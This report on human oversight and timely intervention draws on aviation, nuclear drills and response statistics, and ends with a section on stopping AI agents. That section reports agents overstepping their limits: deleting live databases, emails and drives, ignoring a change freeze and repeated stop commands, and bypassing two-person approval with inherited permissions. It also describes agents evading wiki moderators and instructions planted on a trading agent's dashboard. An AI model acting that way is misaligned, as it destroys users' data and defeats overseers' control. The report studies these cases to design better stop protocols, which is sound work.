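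When a person still has to check something, it helps to tie the check to an event that always happens. Many pilots switch on the taxi light when they are cleared to land, as a reminder that they have clearance. The reminder works only if they look at the switch before touching down. One pilot on the observed flights always looked at it at 500 feet. Similarly, the analyst could inspect a few merged records whenever she takes over a shift, although a small sample would miss many partial failures.

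### Interpreting: alarms that people have learned to doubt

Flight 447's stall warning had already sounded twice, briefly, just after the autopilot disconnected. BEA thought the crew might have believed those warnings were false and so disregarded the long one that followed. Its other possible reasons were that the pilots had rarely heard the warning in training, that no display confirmed it, and that some of the copilots' training material had linked shaking with flying too fast as well as with a stall. The aircraft was shaking, which on an A330 happens only near a stall. These reasons remain possibilities because the recorders captured what the pilots said and did but not what they thought.

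The air traffic controllers had their own harmless explanation for the crew's silence. Long-range radio reception was poor that day, so the controller on the Brazilian side wasn't surprised when the crew sent no position reports. He didn't call them, probably because he expected no answer. Staff at Marshall also took silence as reassurance.

False alarms make such explanations more attractive. Lee and Seppelt report that people's trust in an automated system falls when it performs badly and recovers slowly, often staying low after the system has improved. An analyst at the records company would have good reason to distrust her check for unusual date changes. It runs 144 times a day and raises about three alarms a day, and only 4.3 percent of its alarms are real. If real failures occur independently, there is a 41 percent chance that the first 20 alarms she investigates, about a week's worth,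 will all be false. Comparing dates with the original forms takes her about ten minutes per alarm, and by the second week she may well be comparing five dates instead of 30.

The company could reduce the false alarms, for instance by having the software recognise batches of old forms. Since trust recovers slowly, it would also have to show analysts that the new alarms deserve more attention than the old ones. Requiring staff to rule out the dangerous cause first can also help, but only if someone raises the question. The two copilots, for example, never discussed whether the stall warning was real.

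### Deciding under surprise

Psychologists use "surprise" to mean a mismatch between what people see and what they expected. It differs from startle, the bodily reaction to something sudden or loud. A surprised person has to form a new understanding of the situation before she can choose what to do, and this takes time and mental effort. According to a study for EASA, the European aviation regulator, surprised or startled pilots may discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

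Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) presented 18 active Boeing 747 pilots with emergencies the way they had practised them, and then with the same emergencies in an unfamiliar form. According to a summary, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all of the pilots responded correctly when the emergencies were presented as practised. They took longer to respond to unexpected events and had difficulty applying what they had learned. But the researchers did not report checking whether the pilots had been surprised.

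A later experiment, reported in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017), included that check. The researchers put 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, into a moving simulator. The pilots first practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls. Each then met the same stall twice, once after a warning and once by surprise, in varying order. To create the surprise, the researchers told the pilots that the session would move on to sensory illusions, and asked each one to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles just as the stall began.

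| | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Began by lowering the nose, without large roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Controlled the recovery well enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

When surprised, 14 pilots met fewer of the four criteria for a good recovery than when they were not, six met the same number, and none met more. Part of the two-second delay probably came from looking away from the instruments. Looking away is less likely to explain why ten more pilots got the first action wrong when surprised, minutes after practising the right one. Still, every pilot recovered safely, and Landman and colleagues acknowledge that fully proficient pilots might resist surprise better. The pilots also reported about the same anxiety whether or not they were surprised, so the experiment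 may underestimate how much performance suffers when people fear for their lives.

When a protocol has a limit of 15 or 50 minutes, a two-second delay doesn't matter, but an operator who starts with the wrong action can use up the remaining time on it. Training may help. In a study by a researcher named Gillen, reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, crews with targeted training coped equally well with one emergency at high altitude and one at low altitude. Success in the high-altitude emergency depended most on identifying the problem. Gillen stressed that the training was meant only to help crews through the period when they could not think clearly, not to remove the startle response.

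The other remedy is to make the first step so simple that a confused person can do it. The analyst can turn off the records agent's editing access without understanding anything about the failure. Pilots have no equivalent step because someone must keep flying the aircraft.

### Deciding in company

A second person may fail to catch the first one's mistake because people defer to rank and to supposed expertise. On the 60 observed flights, monitoring captains caught 27.9 percent of the first officer's departures from procedure, while monitoring first officers caught 12.1 percent of the captain's. The observer could not tell whether first officers noticed less or kept quiet more often.

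Simulator experiments by Orasanu, Fischer and colleagues, summarised by Dismukes and Berman, suggest that reluctance to speak is one reason people act late. Captains were more likely to challenge a first officer's error than first officers were to challenge a captain's. Captains tended to give commands, while first officers tended to hint. Both challenged risky errors more often than minor ones, but first officers were less likely to speak if the captain would lose face. When asked why they had said nothing, pilots of both ranks most often answered that the error was too small to matter, and next most often that they hadn't noticed it.

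Seniority doesn't fully explain why people act late. On Flight 447, the monitoring pilot had more than twice his colleague's flying hours. He asked for a descent, and at one point he said "controls to the left" and took over, but without the formal callout for a change of control. The other pilot took control back almost immediately, also without a callout. BEA called the monitoring pilot's corrections imprecise but sufficient for the short term.

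Dismukes and Berman recommend that the monitoring pilot state a measured deviation, such as "20 knots fast". A number is easier for a junior person to say than "you're doing this wrong", and harder for a senior person to dismiss. They offer no test of this recommendation, and none of the monitoring pilots they observed on an unstable approach used such a call. At the records company, the analyst could similarly say "14 of the last 200 merges have different dates of birth", if she has the figure in front of her.

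When several people share a task, each may also wait for another to act. Flight 447 was due to pass from Brazilian to Senegalese air traffic control shortly after it disappeared. The Brazilian controller expected his colleague in Dakar to call him if the aircraft did not make contact within three minutes of the expected time. The controller in Dakar was waiting for a third centre, Sal in Cape Verde, to tell him that the flight had arrived there. Meanwhile an experimental computer system in Dakar represented the flight without reference to its real position. The first emergency alerts came from Madrid and Brest between 8:22 and 9:09 a.m., at least six hours after the crash. The delay didn't cause the accident, but any survivors in the water would have waited just as long for an alert.

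Naming one decision owner prevents this kind of waiting, as long as that person also has a set time after which hearing nothing is a reason to act. Naming an owner doesn't help if that person lacks accurate information. A controller with sole responsibility for Flight 447 could still have looked at the display in Dakar and seen no cause for concern.

### The visible cost of stopping

Someone who recognises the trigger and knows the decision is hers may still hesitate, because stopping causes an immediate and certain loss, while the harm from waiting is usually uncertain. If the stop succeeds, nobody sees the harm it prevented.

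Many airlines require crews to abandon a landing and go around for another attempt if the approach is unstable at a certain height, meaning that the aircraft is too fast, too high or not set up properly. Going around uses fuel and makes the flight late. Dismukes and Berman recorded 11 unstable approaches on their 60 flights. Two crews corrected the problem before the final height at which the rule applied, 1,000 or 500 feet depending on the airline. Of the nine still unstable at that height, one went around and eight continued the landing.

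All eight landed safely after stabilising between 900 and 200 feet, although the last one touched down too far along the runway. The rule probably looked too cautious to those crews. If one unstable approach in 1,000 ended in an accident, a pilot who continued 50 of them would have a 95 percent chance of never having an accident, and might reasonably feel that experience had proved him right.

Accident records show the danger more clearly, but they make it look more obvious than it was. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) quotes de Courville as saying that about 30 percent of fatal accidents each year involved some criteria for going around. He added that investigators had often identified those criteria afterwards, and that the pilots weren't necessarily aware of them. The figure also leaves out unstable approaches that ended well, so it can't show how risky an unstable approach is.

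Many airlines promise not to blame a crew for abandoning a landing and going around, but doing so still delays the flight and uses more fuel. Dismukes and Berman think the industry underestimates the pressures that remain, such as a strong emphasis on saving fuel, which may influence pilots without their realising it.

A company can also make it easier to see what is lost by waiting. While an alarm is unexplained, the records agent's screen could count down the edits that the backup can still restore: 1,200 left, then 1,160 a minute later. This would remind everyone that the longer they investigate, the less the backup can restore. But the countdown matters only if the edits are wrong, and after enough false alarms staff will know that they usually aren't. They might then ignore the countdown as well as the alarm.

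### Acting and confirming

A person can make the right decision promptly and still lose time because she is out of practice at carrying it out. Lee and Seppelt note that some pilots switch off the autopilot now and then to keep up their manual skills. Logged hours are a poor measure of those skills. In the 30 days before the Flight 447 accident, the pilot flying had logged 61 hours but made only two take-offs and one landing. His colleague had logged 39 hours, with two take-offs and two landings. Neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, which they suddenly had to do in turbulence.

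More hand-flying on ordinary flights might not have helped, since pilots usually do it near the ground, in thicker air. Practice has to include the conditions in which people will need the skill. Even then, a short refresher may not be enough. In the simulator experiment, half the pilots failed to control the recovery properly even when they knew the stall was coming and had just practised.

Flight 447 also shows how badly the last step, confirmation, can fail. The stall warning relied on the aircraft's measured angle to the airflow, but the computers rejected that measurement whenever the indicated speed fell below 60 knots. About a minute and a half into the emergency, the speed fell so low that the warning stopped, although the aircraft was stalled and dropping at 10,000 feet a minute. When the flying pilot correctly pushed the nose down half a minute later, the speed readings became valid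 again and the warning came back.

A pilot who judged his actions by that warning would have concluded that lowering the nose made things worse. Deciding faster doesn't help when the signal is misleading. Designers have to test whether the confirming signal stays reliable throughout the failure, including at its worst. In the records agent's protocol, the analyst confirms a stop by reading the edit count twice. If the counter froze whenever the database was overloaded, she would get the same reading twice while the agent kept editing.

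### Procedural drift

Over months, all of these delays can become normal. Dismukes and Berman examined the outcomes of 518 deviations from procedure on 31 of the flights. In 460 cases, or 89 percent, they found no effect beyond a slightly weaker safeguard. Another 44 put the aircraft into a state the crew had to correct, such as the wrong speed or a switch in the wrong position, and 12 led to further errors.

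A pilot who skips a check is nearly always right that nothing will happen. Checking takes effort every time and very rarely finds a problem, so pilots gradually lose the habit without deciding to drop it. One observer saw pilots perform 17 checklists from memory and give 43 responses without looking, before looking, or incorrectly. Colleagues who see such shortcuts succeed may adopt them, until they become normal practice.

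The study is indirect evidence for drift, because it observed each crew only once and did not track habits over time. Crews who departed from procedure more often before take-off also did so more often afterwards, with a correlation of 0.54. This suggests that habits differ between crews, but some of the correlation could reflect how closely the observer could watch on a given flight.

Managers can slow drift by telling people about the checks they skipped, even when nothing went wrong. They can also ask whether the rule is realistic. Five of the eight crews who continued an unstable approach had stabilised by 500 feet, so Dismukes and Berman questioned whether a 1,000-foot limit was practical. A lower limit that crews obey may protect passengers better than a higher one they ignore. But a company that relaxes a rule whenever people break it is following the drift instead of correcting it,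 so it needs evidence that the new limit is safe. A long run without accidents is weak evidence when accidents are so rare.

### Careless operators or costly rules?

After a late response, managers often say that the operator failed to follow the procedure, while researchers who study organisations are more likely to say that the company discouraged operators from following it. Both can be true of the same event, but they call for different remedies. Retraining or disciplining operators won't help much if they have learned that a prompt stop leads to an unpleasant meeting.

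According to Dismukes and Berman, if an airline forbids any departure from its landing rules, presses crews hard to be on time, and gives them no guidance on reconciling the two, pilots will probably conclude that the rules are a formality. They call this a "wink and a nod" and warn that it can spread to other procedures. Gaube and colleagues argue that a person overseeing an AI system can intervene only if she understands when action is needed and has enough control to take it. In their account, an organisation that gives her the responsibility without that understanding and control creates an illusion of human control.

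Several kinds of evidence help to separate the explanations in a particular case:

| Evidence | Points to the operators | Points to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts late | A few people, in many situations | Most people who face the same situation |
| What followed earlier needless stops | Managers supported whoever stopped | Whoever stopped had to justify the cost |
| How managers treated earlier breaches | They corrected them | They knew and let them pass |
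| What the person had at the time | Clear readings, enough time and a working control | One or more of these was missing |
| What happens when stopping becomes cheaper | People are still late | People stop sooner |

The unstable approaches fit the organisational explanation fairly well. Eight of nine crews made the same choice, and unstable approaches occurred at all three airlines. But crews on late flights did not depart from procedures more often than others. This is weak evidence against time pressure as the cause, because only 15 of the flights were late.

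Flight 447 doesn't fully fit either explanation. Nothing suggests that the copilots chose to ignore the procedure or had anything to lose by calling for it. They no longer understood the situation. But BEA found that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the same procedure when they lost airspeed information, and that the industry's reporting systems had neither identified nor corrected the pattern. Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes could ice up. Air France had fitted the replacement model to the first of its aircraft the day before Flight 447 took off, and the European regulator had decided not to make the change compulsory. The flying pilot's inputs were wrong, but an organisation can't rely on a procedure that it knows crews don't use.

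The pilots in the simulator experiments had no fuel to save or schedule to keep and had every reason to do well, but surprise still made most of them perform worse. So anyone reviewing a late action should first find out whether the operator realised that the rule applied, and only then ask whether she disobeyed it or feared the consequences of obeying it. If she didn't realise it applied, better displays and training are more promising than discipline or a no-blame policy.

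The company with the records agent could answer some of this from its own logs. Suppose ten analysts share the job, and a review finds 12 late stops in six months. If two analysts account for ten of them, the company should look at how those two work. If the late stops are spread across all ten analysts but nearly all fall on weekdays, when a sales manager phones to ask why the agent is idle, the company should talk to the sales manager. It could tell him to stop calling for three months and see whether the analysts stop the agent sooner, though with only two late stops a month, a modest improvement could easily be chance.

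## Testing whether the protocol produces prompt action

The company with the records agent has only two late stops a month, so it would take a long time to learn from real events whether its analysts act promptly. It can find out sooner by running tests. Cheap tests find faults in the text and the equipment, but only more expensive ones show how long people need when nobody has told them that something is wrong.

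### Five tests, from cheapest to most expensive

A desk review may take only an afternoon. Someone who didn't write the protocol checks that it settles all seven items, that staff have enough time, and that related documents agree. At Marshall, a reviewer could have seen that the control-room procedures didn't match the analysts' flowchart. When a plant's safety analysis relies on an operator's action, the NRC wants a team that didn't do the analysis to make the first check of it, because that team is more likely to spot unwritten assumptions. If the time margin is limited, for example under 30 minutes, the NRC wants the team to use at least two methods.

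In a walk-through, staff go through the steps at the real controls without time pressure. The analyst might discover that her account can pause the agent but can't turn off its editing access, or that the database engineer's phone number is out of date. If the analyst will be on call at home, she should try the steps there.

In a discussion exercise, a leader reveals a scenario piece by piece to everyone who would respond and asks each person what they would do. If the analyst and her manager each expect the other to decide, the company has found a serious fault at no risk. But the exercise can't show how long anything takes, because people describe tasks instead of doing them. The analyst can say "I'd compare the forms" in two seconds, when the comparison would take her ten minutes.

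A simulator run happens in real time. The company could set up a copy of the agent and its database, and a tester could introduce bad merges. In nuclear simulators, the NRC wants information to reach the crew with the same delays as in the plant. It also wants the simulator to include displays that the scenario doesn't require, since they can affect how people use the ones they need.

Of the five tests, only an unannounced drill on the live system reaches people during ordinary work. The tester could feed the automatic check some bad merges of made-up customers, so that a real page goes to an analyst who is busy with something else. On a pipeline or in a reactor, false readings could provoke a dangerous response, so the simulator is usually better.

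The company should start with the cheap tests, which can catch simple errors such as a wrong phone number before it pays for a live drill. Idaho National Laboratory similarly recommends testing control rooms throughout their design instead of waiting for a late test of the whole system.

### Drills that include the hardest step

If the tester announces, "The agent is merging the wrong customers, please respond," the analyst only has to carry out the stop. One of the Halden simulator studies mentioned earlier, *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009), shows how much such a drill can leave out. The study timed 14 crews as they found and isolated a steam generator with a ruptured tube. In the plain version, radiation alarms sounded almost at once. In the masked version, a steam pipe broke at nearly the same time and the remaining radiation readings failed.

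| | Plain version | Masked version |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Fastest and slowest crews | 10 and 21 minutes | 20 and 45 minutes |
| Median | 15 minutes | about 26 minutes |
| Crews that missed the limit | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Average time from starting the emergency procedures to reaching the right one | 7 minutes | almost 21 minutes |
| Average time to isolate the generator after that | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |

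The crews spent almost all the extra time working out what had happened. They normally practised tube ruptures in a simulator twice a year, but half still missed the time limit when the usual sign was absent. The limits reflected how quickly trainers expected crews to act, so missing one did not mean the reactor would have been damaged.

The plain version also poorly predicted which crews would struggle in the masked one. The crew that took 45 minutes in the masked version had taken about 14 in the plain one, and the only crew to miss the time limit in the plain version met it in the masked one. A plant that ran only the plain drill would have retrained the wrong crew. However, each crew did each version only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

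Drills also need the whole team. In one Halden crew, the reactor operator suggested the right procedure but the supervisor favoured another, and they discussed it for several minutes. A test of the operator alone would have missed that delay. Enbridge similarly trained operators, analysts and supervisors individually, so its training never showed how they would decide together. In drills for the records agent, the deputy, the manager and the database engineer should all play their own roles.

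Some drills should be false alarms. If every drill is a real failure, a team that stops the agent at every alarm will get a perfect score. The company could prepare two drills that begin with the same date alarm and the same batch of old forms, and have the agent swap days and months in only one.

### What to measure

Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues (1984), in *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, modelled a nuclear operator's response as detecting a disturbance, processing the information, operating equipment and recovering from errors. Their model predicts a range of completion times with a probability for each, because the same task takes different people different times. The company can record its drills in a similar way:

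| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the start of the failure until someone acknowledges the alarm |
| Time to decide | From then until the decision owner chooses to stop or carry on |
| Time to act | From the decision until the agent loses its editing access |
| Time to confirm | From then until the second matching edit count |
| Share of runs inside the limit | Runs with a real failure that staff stopped in time, divided by all runs with a real failure |
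| Needless stops | False-alarm runs that ended in a stop, divided by all false-alarm runs |

Software logs can provide most of these times. The moment of decision is harder to record, and an observer who asks "Have you decided yet?" will hurry the analyst. It is better for her to log her decision as part of the protocol, so that she does the same in a drill as in a real failure.

The company should also record whether a person or the software stopped the agent. If the 15-minute timer stopped it in eight of ten date-alarm drills, the customer records were safe, but the analysts were not finishing their investigations in time.

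Slow runs matter more than the average because harm occurs only when a response passes the limit. Suppose two teams practise daytime merge failures, in which the analyst has to stop the agent within 50 minutes. The first team takes 25 minutes in nine drills and 75 in the tenth, an average of 30. The second always takes between 34 and 40 minutes and averages 37. If every edit is wrong, the agent would make 3,000 bad edits in the first team's slow run, 1,000 more than the backup can restore, so that team would lose records despite its faster average. The agent would make at most 1,600 in any of the second team's runs.

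The NRC requires that, for operator actions a safety analysis relies on, the crews' average time not exceed the earlier estimate and every crew finish within the time available, with a margin. If crews can't meet both requirements, the plant has to change the design and test it again, or consider automating the action.

Each slow run is also worth examining separately. Halden's slowest crew changed to the right procedure because of a radiation reading, whereas most crews in the masked version relied on the rising water level in the damaged generator. This suggests adding training or a written criterion based on the water level, rather than faster controls, which would have saved little time.

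### What a clean record proves

Suppose the analysts stop the agent in time in all of 20 drills. Let *p* be the probability that any one response is late. If the drills are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

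For 20 drills, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but 20 drills are too few to show that.

Quality Digest gives the same formula rearranged to find the number of tests: n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where *C* is the confidence and *R* is the success rate to be shown. For a success rate of 99 percent and 95 percent confidence, *n* is 298.1, so the company would need 299 successes without a failure.

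| Drills, all successful | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

3/*n* is a good approximation when there are more than 30 trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had never had a particular complication and might conclude that they never would.

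At one drill a week, 299 drills would take nearly six years. The calculation also requires the tests to be independent, as *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) notes in its definition of a success run. Twenty drills with the same two analysts and the same scenario are closer to two independent tests than to 20. If the company changes the protocol or the agent halfway through, the earlier successes may no longer count.

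The company should apply the formula to whole runs rather than to each step. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. For example, if staff used 14 percent as the failure rate for each of the five steps from noticing to confirming, they would calculate a 53 percent chance that at least one step fails. But the 20 drills tested all five steps together, so the limit for the whole response is still 14 percent.

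Response times give more information than a count of successes. Suppose half the drills took less than 20 minutes and one in six took more than 32. If the times follow a log-normal curve, about 3 percent of responses would pass the 50-minute limit, but the company would have a better than even chance of seeing no late response in 20 drills. The 3 percent estimate depends on how the slowest responses are distributed, and 20 drills provide little evidence about that.

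### How nuclear regulators validate a control room

Nuclear regulators can't ask for 299 runs of every accident, so they concentrate on making each run difficult and fair. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), known as NUREG-0711, sets out the method that NRC staff use to review new and modified control rooms. The NRC still referred to it for detailed review procedures in January 2026.

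The people who run the final tests must never have worked on the design. The crews being tested should be ordinary licensed operators, and some crews should be at minimum staffing. The plant may not use designers, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews picked because they perform well. It trains the test crews as it would any other staff, without rehearsing the test scenarios, and pilots the test on other people first.

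NRC reviewers also check whether the test scenarios favour the design. The tests shouldn't rely too heavily on "textbook" accidents or on scenarios that are easy to set up or expected to go well. They have to include heavy workloads, sudden bursts of activity after quiet periods, problems that the procedures don't fully address and, as far as possible, fatigue. The guide's example of a problem that the procedures don't fully address is a ruptured steam-generator tube with failed radiation monitors, much like Halden's masked version.

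Before testing, the plant decides which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help explain the results. It must correct any problem that a pass/fail measure reveals before the design is accepted. It allows a margin for error when interpreting the results because performance may vary more in real use than in the tests.

The number of crews to test depends on the kind of action. The NRC wants every crew tested on actions that an existing plant's safety analysis relies on. For manual actions during a fire, it accepts a first demonstration by one randomly selected crew if the plant adds the extra time described earlier, but it wants repeat demonstrations of complex actions, such as those with many alarms or an ambiguous situation.

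After the control room opens, the plant doesn't have to repeat the full validation, but it has to keep checking that performance hasn't declined. In papers collected by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021), specialists were still discussing what "reasonable confidence" in a validation means and how to set the pass criteria.

### How software firms rehearse outages

Software firms can rehearse more often because they can usually restart a server within minutes. Google's engineers practise with a role-playing game called Wheel of Misfortune, in which one engineer talks through a past or invented outage while a colleague describes what the screens would show. Google also holds larger exercises that deliberately disrupt real systems and offices.

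Netflix wrote Chaos Monkey to shut down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to deal with any trouble. It mainly tests whether the service survives without human help. If it does, nobody has to respond, so the test provides little evidence of how promptly people would act.

Firms that describe such rehearsals tend to report the weaknesses they found, and seldom compare response times with and without rehearsal. The threefold improvement that Google's engineers reported was for written playbooks. Rehearsals plausibly make people faster, but a company that wants to know by how much will have to time its own staff.

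### Objections to drills

A live drill that ends in a real stop costs the records company $3,000, the same as any other daytime stop. Twenty such drills would cost $60,000, as much as one uncontrolled failure, and 299 would cost nearly $900,000. To limit the cost, the company can do most of its testing on the copy and save live drills for what the copy can't test, such as whether a busy analyst answers her page. Normal work also provides some evidence, because the date check raises about 90 alarms a month, nearly all of them false, and the log records how quickly analysts acknowledge each one.

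Another objection is that a drill can damage the live system or hide a real failure. The tester should use made-up records, avoid days when the system already has problems, and have an observer who watches for real faults and can end the drill at once. Staff may also start dismissing real alarms as drills. The company can require them to treat every alarm as real until the agent has stopped, and only then tell them it was a drill.

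The most serious objection is that people learn the drill instead of the task. If the test always comes on the first Tuesday of the month and involves merged customers, good results show only that analysts are ready for that fault at that time. The company can vary the time and the fault, and keep some scenarios for testing only. Once it has used one of those scenarios to teach people what went wrong, it needs a new one for the next test.

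Even a varied drill may lack the pressures of real work. The NRC says validation tests may be limited because they don't include conflicts between safety and productivity. When a plant relies on operators to act early, ONR wants their training to emphasise the decision, including the pressure of its commercial impact. A drill could recreate this pressure by having the sales manager phone to ask why the agent is idle. Staff in a simulator also tend to expect an emergency, so the company should treat its simulator response times as optimistic.

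The company can't rely on another organisation's results either. The NRC has published a warning that findings from one simulator study often don't transfer to others, because plants and studies differ.

### What an auditor can check from the records

A protocol can meet every rule of good writing and still fail in use, so an auditor should look at what people did with it. For the operator actions mentioned earlier, the NRC lets plants keep their monitoring results on site but expects them to be available for inspection. An auditor at any organisation could ask for these records:

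- The date of each team's last drill, including night shifts and shifts with minimum staffing.
- The time of every run, counted from the start of the failure, with the slowest runs included.
- The number of drills that were unannounced, ambiguous or false alarms.
- The names of the people who designed and scored the drills, to check that they didn't write the protocol.
- The cause of each late response, the change that followed, and the result of a new test with a different scenario.
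- The version of the protocol and of the automated system in each drill, and any changes since.
- The log of real alarms, including any failures that staff explained away.
- Every needless stop, and how managers treated the person who ordered it.

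## Protocols for AI agents and driverless cars

Pilots and reactor crews usually have at least a few minutes to act on a failure, but people overseeing an AI agent may have only seconds. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent on a routine task deleted the live database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds. Even with a perfect protocol, staff could not have stopped the deletion once it had begun.

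### What is different about agents

An AI agent can complete a harmful action before anyone reads its log. At PocketOS, an agent deleted live data using an access token that was meant for managing internet domains but also allowed deletion. A token limited to domains would have prevented the loss without any human response. If an agent needs the power to delete, the company can build in a delay, for instance by having the storage system keep deleted files for a week. Google's Antigravity agent had no such safeguard when it wiped a user's whole drive partition while clearing one project's cache. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

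Other failures are slow but raise no alarm. An agent from Lovable, a website-building tool, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the fault, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) propose judging AI in critical infrastructure partly by the time between detecting a failure and containing it. That time is worth measuring, but like any measure that starts at detection, it would not show how long a fault had gone unnoticed.

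Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also leave things worse than finishing or never starting, so the safe state depends on the phase of the work, as it does with aircraft. Suppose an agent is moving customer accounts to a new system, and staff stop it after it has deleted an old account but before it has created the new one. That customer now has no account. Programmers can prevent this by grouping the two changes into one transaction, which the database either completes or cancels as a whole. But no database can cancel both a card payment and a hotel booking, so the protocol has to name someone to complete or reverse such steps by hand.

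An agent may harm someone who has no connection with it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, described an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not reverse the change. The customer who lost the place had no way to stop the assistant and no reason to suspect that an agent was involved.

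Even people who suspect a problem may be unable to stop it. Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents, which researchers linked to OpenAI, communicated through pages on a German wiki. When the moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others. The activity ended abruptly after visitors from web addresses connected with OpenAI came to the site. The researchers inferred from the timing alone that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down.

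Outsiders therefore need a way to reach someone who can stop the agent, just as the residents who smelled oil at Marshall needed a way to reach Enbridge. An agent that visits other people's websites could identify its operator and give a contact address, and the protocol could treat a complaint sent there as a trigger.

### What a stop has to include

An alignment director at Meta, whose field is making AI systems do what people intend, watched an agent built on the OpenClaw software start deleting emails from her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

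Her commands went through the same channel as her ordinary instructions. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which competes with everything else the agent has been told. They cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a company founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. A stop control has to act on something outside the agent, such as the computer it runs on or the accounts it uses.

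Ending the program is also only one part of the job:

| What staff do | What it prevents | How they confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the run from outside the agent | Further steps in the current task | The program no longer appears on the machine |
| Revoke its passwords, tokens and login sessions | Another run or program using the same access | A test login fails |
| Cancel queued actions | Payments, messages and scheduled jobs going ahead without the agent | Every queue is empty |
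| Copy the logs before restarting or deleting anything | Loss of the record of what needs reversing | Somebody opens the copy |
| Look for copies still running | A second run or a helper agent continuing the task | None of the agent's accounts shows activity for a set time |

An agent's access is harder to revoke when the agent uses a person's permissions. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug in December 2025, inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In such a case, cutting off the agent could also lock out the engineer, who may be the best person to repair the damage. Giving every agent its own account avoids this problem and makes the agent's actions identifiable in the logs.

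Queued actions may already be under way outside the computer when staff try to stop them. An Australian telecommunications firm's incident-management software kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff were trying to stop it. Halting the software would not have recalled the technicians already on their way, so somebody also had to call them back. Queues can also be hard to see. An attacker planted instructions on one trading agent's dashboard, and nobody noticed them until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet.

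The best order of steps depends on how fast the harm is growing. If an agent is deleting data, staff should revoke its access first, because that works even if the program keeps running. If it is halfway through a transfer and doing no harm, they can let it finish the current item. In either case, they should copy the logs before deleting the virtual machine the agent ran on. An engineer in a hurry may think deleting the machine is the cleanest way to stop the agent.

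A company often doesn't need to stop everything. Wang and colleagues found that most of the controls in the incidents they studied were at the extremes. Figma, for example, disabled a whole feature when its design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app. A less extreme control would be to take away an agent's permission to change anything but let it keep reading and reporting. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31, whereas an agent with permission only to report would have given him a list.

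### What 695 incidents show

Those cases come from a larger collection by Wang and colleagues, who started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents as of 17 June 2026. They searched for known agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the linked news reports and kept 695 in which an agent's failure arose in its dealings with people.

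They sorted the failures into 12 types and each incident into one of two levels of autonomy. At low autonomy, a person took part in each contribution the system made. At high autonomy, the system made and carried out decisions itself, while people delegated, approved or observed. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed closely. Four of the types bear directly on intervention:

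| Type of failure | All 695 incidents | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The error was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over control failed | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| The people affected could not undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

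One incident can appear in several rows. The second row has by far the largest contrast, and it fits what happened at PocketOS. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about how common each failure is in practice. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

The first row probably understates the problem for autonomous agents. A failure enters these databases only if someone finds it and a journalist writes about it. Any reader can check a quotation that a chatbot invented in a published report, but an agent's mistake may be in a company's private files. The share of undetected failures in the databases could therefore look lower at high autonomy because more of those failures have yet to be found.

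The 42 failed stops don't show how often stopping an agent fails, because nobody reports the thousands of times it may have worked. The collection also lacks some incidents from the sources it searched. In a random sample of 280 records that the search had left out, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the total.

Companies' own disclosures avoid some of these problems but create others. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. It warns that companies may have missed much worse incidents or not reported them. A company that publishes a lot will also look worse in such a collection than one that publishes nothing.

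Neither public database records how many actions an agent had taken since a person last gave input, whether it had to pass an approval step, or whether anyone could undo the result. Wang and colleagues recommend recording all three, and a company can do this in its own records. The number of actions is especially useful to a protocol writer because it shows how much an agent typically does before anyone checks.

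### What organisations did afterwards

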